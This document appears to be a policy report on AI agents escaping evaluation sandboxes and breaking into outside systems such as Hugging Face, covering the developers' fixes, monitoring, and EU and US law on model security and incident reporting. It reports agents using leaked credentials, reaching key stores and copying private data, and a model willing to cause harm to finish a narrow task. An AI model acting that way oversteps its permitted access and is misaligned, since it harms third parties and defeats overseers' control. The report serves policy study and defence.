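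The three environments failed in different ways. OpenAI had blocked internet access but depended on a server with unknown flaws, so it needed a second barrier that would hold if the first failed. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to use it before the tests began. AISI needed network rules that let agents download their tools but not contact strangers, and monitoring that could stop a run in progress.

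Better instructions would be an easy addition. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no access but gets online anyway may conclude that whatever it finds there is part of the simulation. The new wording clearly prohibits access even if a connection exists. Testers should also check that each task has a solution.

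Containment also matters for protecting weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached the service that stores its secret keys. Similar access would help someone trying to steal a model's weights. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had tried to copy itself out of a test, but a company can't assume that every future model will behave the same way.

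### Sites that store models and test data

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected it to hold data related to their test. Benchmark owners therefore have to protect their answers and scoring methods against the models they are testing. An egress limit would help little, since one private archive the agents copied was only 16 MB. Intruders with the same access but different goals could have done much more damage. They might have tried to copy customers' private weights, or to replace a popular model with an altered version that thousands of people would download.

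OpenAI expects criminals and states to use groups of agents like these deliberately. The agents first got into Hugging Face partly by using 14 customers' login codes that were already in a public dataset online. Sites can search for such codes and cancel them, which costs little and should also hinder human attackers.

### Letting outsiders test a model safely

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed, but each tester is another possible route to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published the paper in May 2026, before any of the incidents became public. It distinguishes six types of access, from sending a model questions to examining its internal workings, its training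 data or the computers it runs on.

They rate each type against seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after it should have ended

A tester who can only send the model questions cannot copy the weights directly, but may miss weaknesses that someone with white-box access would find. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend giving testers only the access their work requires, for a limited time, and dividing responsibility for security between the developer and the tester. If the developer of Mythos Preview had limited its access keys this way, the contractors who misused one that spring could have done less with it.

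Google supported the research, and Hurel and colleagues say their severity ratings are only indicative. They did not cover testing by government regulators or models with openly available weights. Their seven risks mostly concern what could happen to the developer's model. In Anthropic's three incidents, however, models inside a tester's environment broke into companies unconnected to the test. Agreements with testers need to cover both kinds of risk, including who checks the network and who has to tell the victims.

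### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its test environment, restricted outgoing connections and moved risky tests into stronger sandboxes. It locked away the research model's weights and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. AI monitors now read agents' reasoning during tests and training. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

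OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly, because staff received a warning then and decided to carry on.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also sets out rules for outside testers, who should keep internet access off by default, verify this before every test, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic had already blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to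 systems that hold weights or customer data. It admits that it overlooked tests in this earlier work, especially those run by outsiders.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. By the end of August it blamed both, saying that Claude had reasoned its way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

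### What Congress still wanted to know

The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both companies. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar led a group of lawmakers who sent Anthropic questions in August, and he found its reply insufficient. Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company had not released the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. He added that it had not said which internal systems such a model could reach, or whether anyone had noticed strange network traffic before 23 July. Casar asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's.

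Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold some transcripts, since they could expose the victims' weaknesses. But that does not explain why it could not give a count of earlier incidents or say whether the three it found were the only ones.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would make large developers report certain serious incidents only if they happen outside red-teaming and other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so the bill might not have required the company to report the attack.

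## What European and American law requires

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke European law when their agents attacked outside companies depends on the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act puts adversarial testing and cybersecurity in one list of duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models must:

- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests
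- assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the most advanced abilities
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

These duties apply to any company that sells in Europe, including American companies. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept this rule (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

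### Which models the Act covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, or individual calculations. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million to rent. Grok 4's training run took 35 times as many chip-hours. A company whose model is over the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

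The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice on safety and security assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the best. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or look at what models can do.

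### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define "adequate" cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a more detailed way to comply. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements.

A company that signs the Code must name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, among them AI models that try to copy themselves out, and outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. This is close to RAND's description of a criminal syndicate, so the legal guideline is roughly SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly just reach or just miss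 that level. The Code also mentions "other expected threat actors", which leaves each company to decide whether to expect attacks by a state.

The Code then lists security measures. The company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and sets up an alert for when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. At least every six months, it checks who and what may access them. It also runs background checks on people who could reach the weights, tests employees' integrity, and limits how fast data can leave through software that uses the weights. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose.

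The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies several of the most demanding measures, including confidential computing, outside security reviews and red-teaming of the company's network. This lets a company skip measures that don't suit its systems, but it also makes it harder for the Commission to prove that a company has done too little.

The Code requires adversarial testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and further training. This should rule out relying on a fixed list of old attacks, although the Code sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days.

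Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company must give some evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The evaluators need proper security of their own.

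The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The company has to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so under this rule it would have had until 25 July to report. Such a deadline does little good if a company isn't watching its models closely. Anthropic did not notice its April incidents for about three months.

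Companies must also explain their security measures to the Commission's AI Office, including how far these follow guidance such as RAND's report. The public may get only a summary.

### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

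The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. Each company has answered two sets of questions, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, a Taiwanese news article (黃, 2026). In the second set, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesperson would not reveal the number of incidents. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

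The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, and pointed out that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

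Scannell's reading fits the wording better for the research model that carried out most of OpenAI's attack, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Attacking a company with European customers does not put the model on sale in Europe, though the official's argument does explain why Europe has an interest in the case. The argument for the exemption is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has sold to customers. If Anthropic ran any of the tests after releasing that model in Europe, the model was past the stage the exemption covers.

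The Commission could also argue that the companies assessed their risks badly. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more promising because it concerns how a company manages its models overall. The definition is still an obstacle, and neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

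### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe any particular protection, so a company could comply by following a framework that commits it to very little.

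The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including how far it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to use any. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office:

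- unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count)

The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a spy quietly copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it unless somebody was hurt. This is a serious weakness because the harm may come years after the theft, and the state could do more to limit it if it knew early. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

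New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that cut the fines and brought the law much closer to California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

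| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Adequate protection, with measures listed in the Code | Publish and follow the company's own practices | Similar to California |
| Adversarial testing | Required | Not required by name, but the company must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks | Similar to California |
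| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | Similar to California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

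The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes. The state laws probably work mainly through publicity and by making it illegal for a company to misrepresent how it manages these risks.

President Trump wants to replace such state laws with a national policy. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he requested proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Doing so would take Congress or a court.

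### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the European Commission's *Article 53* confirms that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must still test them against attackers and protect the weights until release. The Code's security duties end once the weights are public, because anyone can then download them.

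The Code also exempts a closed model from those duties if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. A thief would have little reason to steal such a model. However, a closed model could be weaker overall and still be better at something dangerous, such as designing viruses. The Code does not specify how to compare models whose strengths differ.

Developers of open models have more reason to object to the duties on safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them through further training, which nobody has reliably achieved for a model whose weights are public. It also calls for a company to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. For a sufficiently dangerous model, following the Code could therefore mean never publishing the weights.

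That would hurt security as well as research. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack on its systems because closed models refused to help. But the Code's requirements become hard to meet only when a model's abilities are themselves an unacceptable risk, and there is then good reason for caution because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

### Proposals for stronger rules and more help

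Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven sets of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe four ways for the United States to improve security at AI companies:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, enforced through inspections, penetration tests by the government, fines and orders to suspend operations.
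- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its security standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could continue to regulate themselves, with more help from the government.

Mitch and colleagues expect the first option to give the most security, including against states, and to cost the industry the most. The other three would be easier on companies but cover fewer of them or set lower standards. Mitch and colleagues do not choose an option, because the right one depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and whether companies have enough reason to protect themselves.

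The help in the fourth option could include intelligence about attackers, government penetration tests and access to government vetting of staff. These would be useful under any of the options, and companies cannot easily buy them. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on partnerships with AI companies is a step in this direction, but it depends on companies choosing to take part. Help alone would not protect the models of a company that decides strong security would slow it down too much.

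In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) calls for binding rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, run regular penetration tests, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. An independent evaluator would review each company's risk reports. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

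Anthropic also proposes broadening California's definition of an incident, so that a company would have to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days even if nobody had been hurt. It opposes any federal law that overrides state laws unless that law is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposals on catastrophic risks.

The framework is vaguer about how strong the security should be. Elsewhere, Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, but here it asks only for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Some of the proposals, such as a channel for reporting distillation attacks to the government and other developers, also serve Anthropic's own interests. However, a requirement to report stolen weights would expose Anthropic to the same embarrassment as its competitors.

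Chris Meserole was more cautious before Congress that June. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he declined to support particular policies and advised building on established security practices and existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new institutions. He also wanted clear guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, which would help them trace distillation campaigns. But leading companies say they already use most of the practices he lists, such as access controls and penetration tests, so the dispute is about how strong these measures should be and who checks them.

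Meta refused to sign the European Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. People who want stricter security can also complain that the rules are vague, because a company can argue for years about what "adequate" or "appropriate" means. More specific rules would be easier to enforce but could soon be out of date. The Code's drafters suggested a review about every two years, but attackers may acquire several new generations of models in that time. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without rewriting the rules by publishing examples of what it considers inadequate.

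Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could keep small firms out of the market, slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. A developer that spent $14 million on a training run might struggle to pay for defences against ten professional hackers, while OpenAI could easily afford them. California and Anthropic deal with this by excluding companies below certain financial thresholds. But a small company's model could be just as dangerous if stolen, so a capability threshold would better identify which weights need protection. Anthropic thinks such a threshold may eventually make sense.
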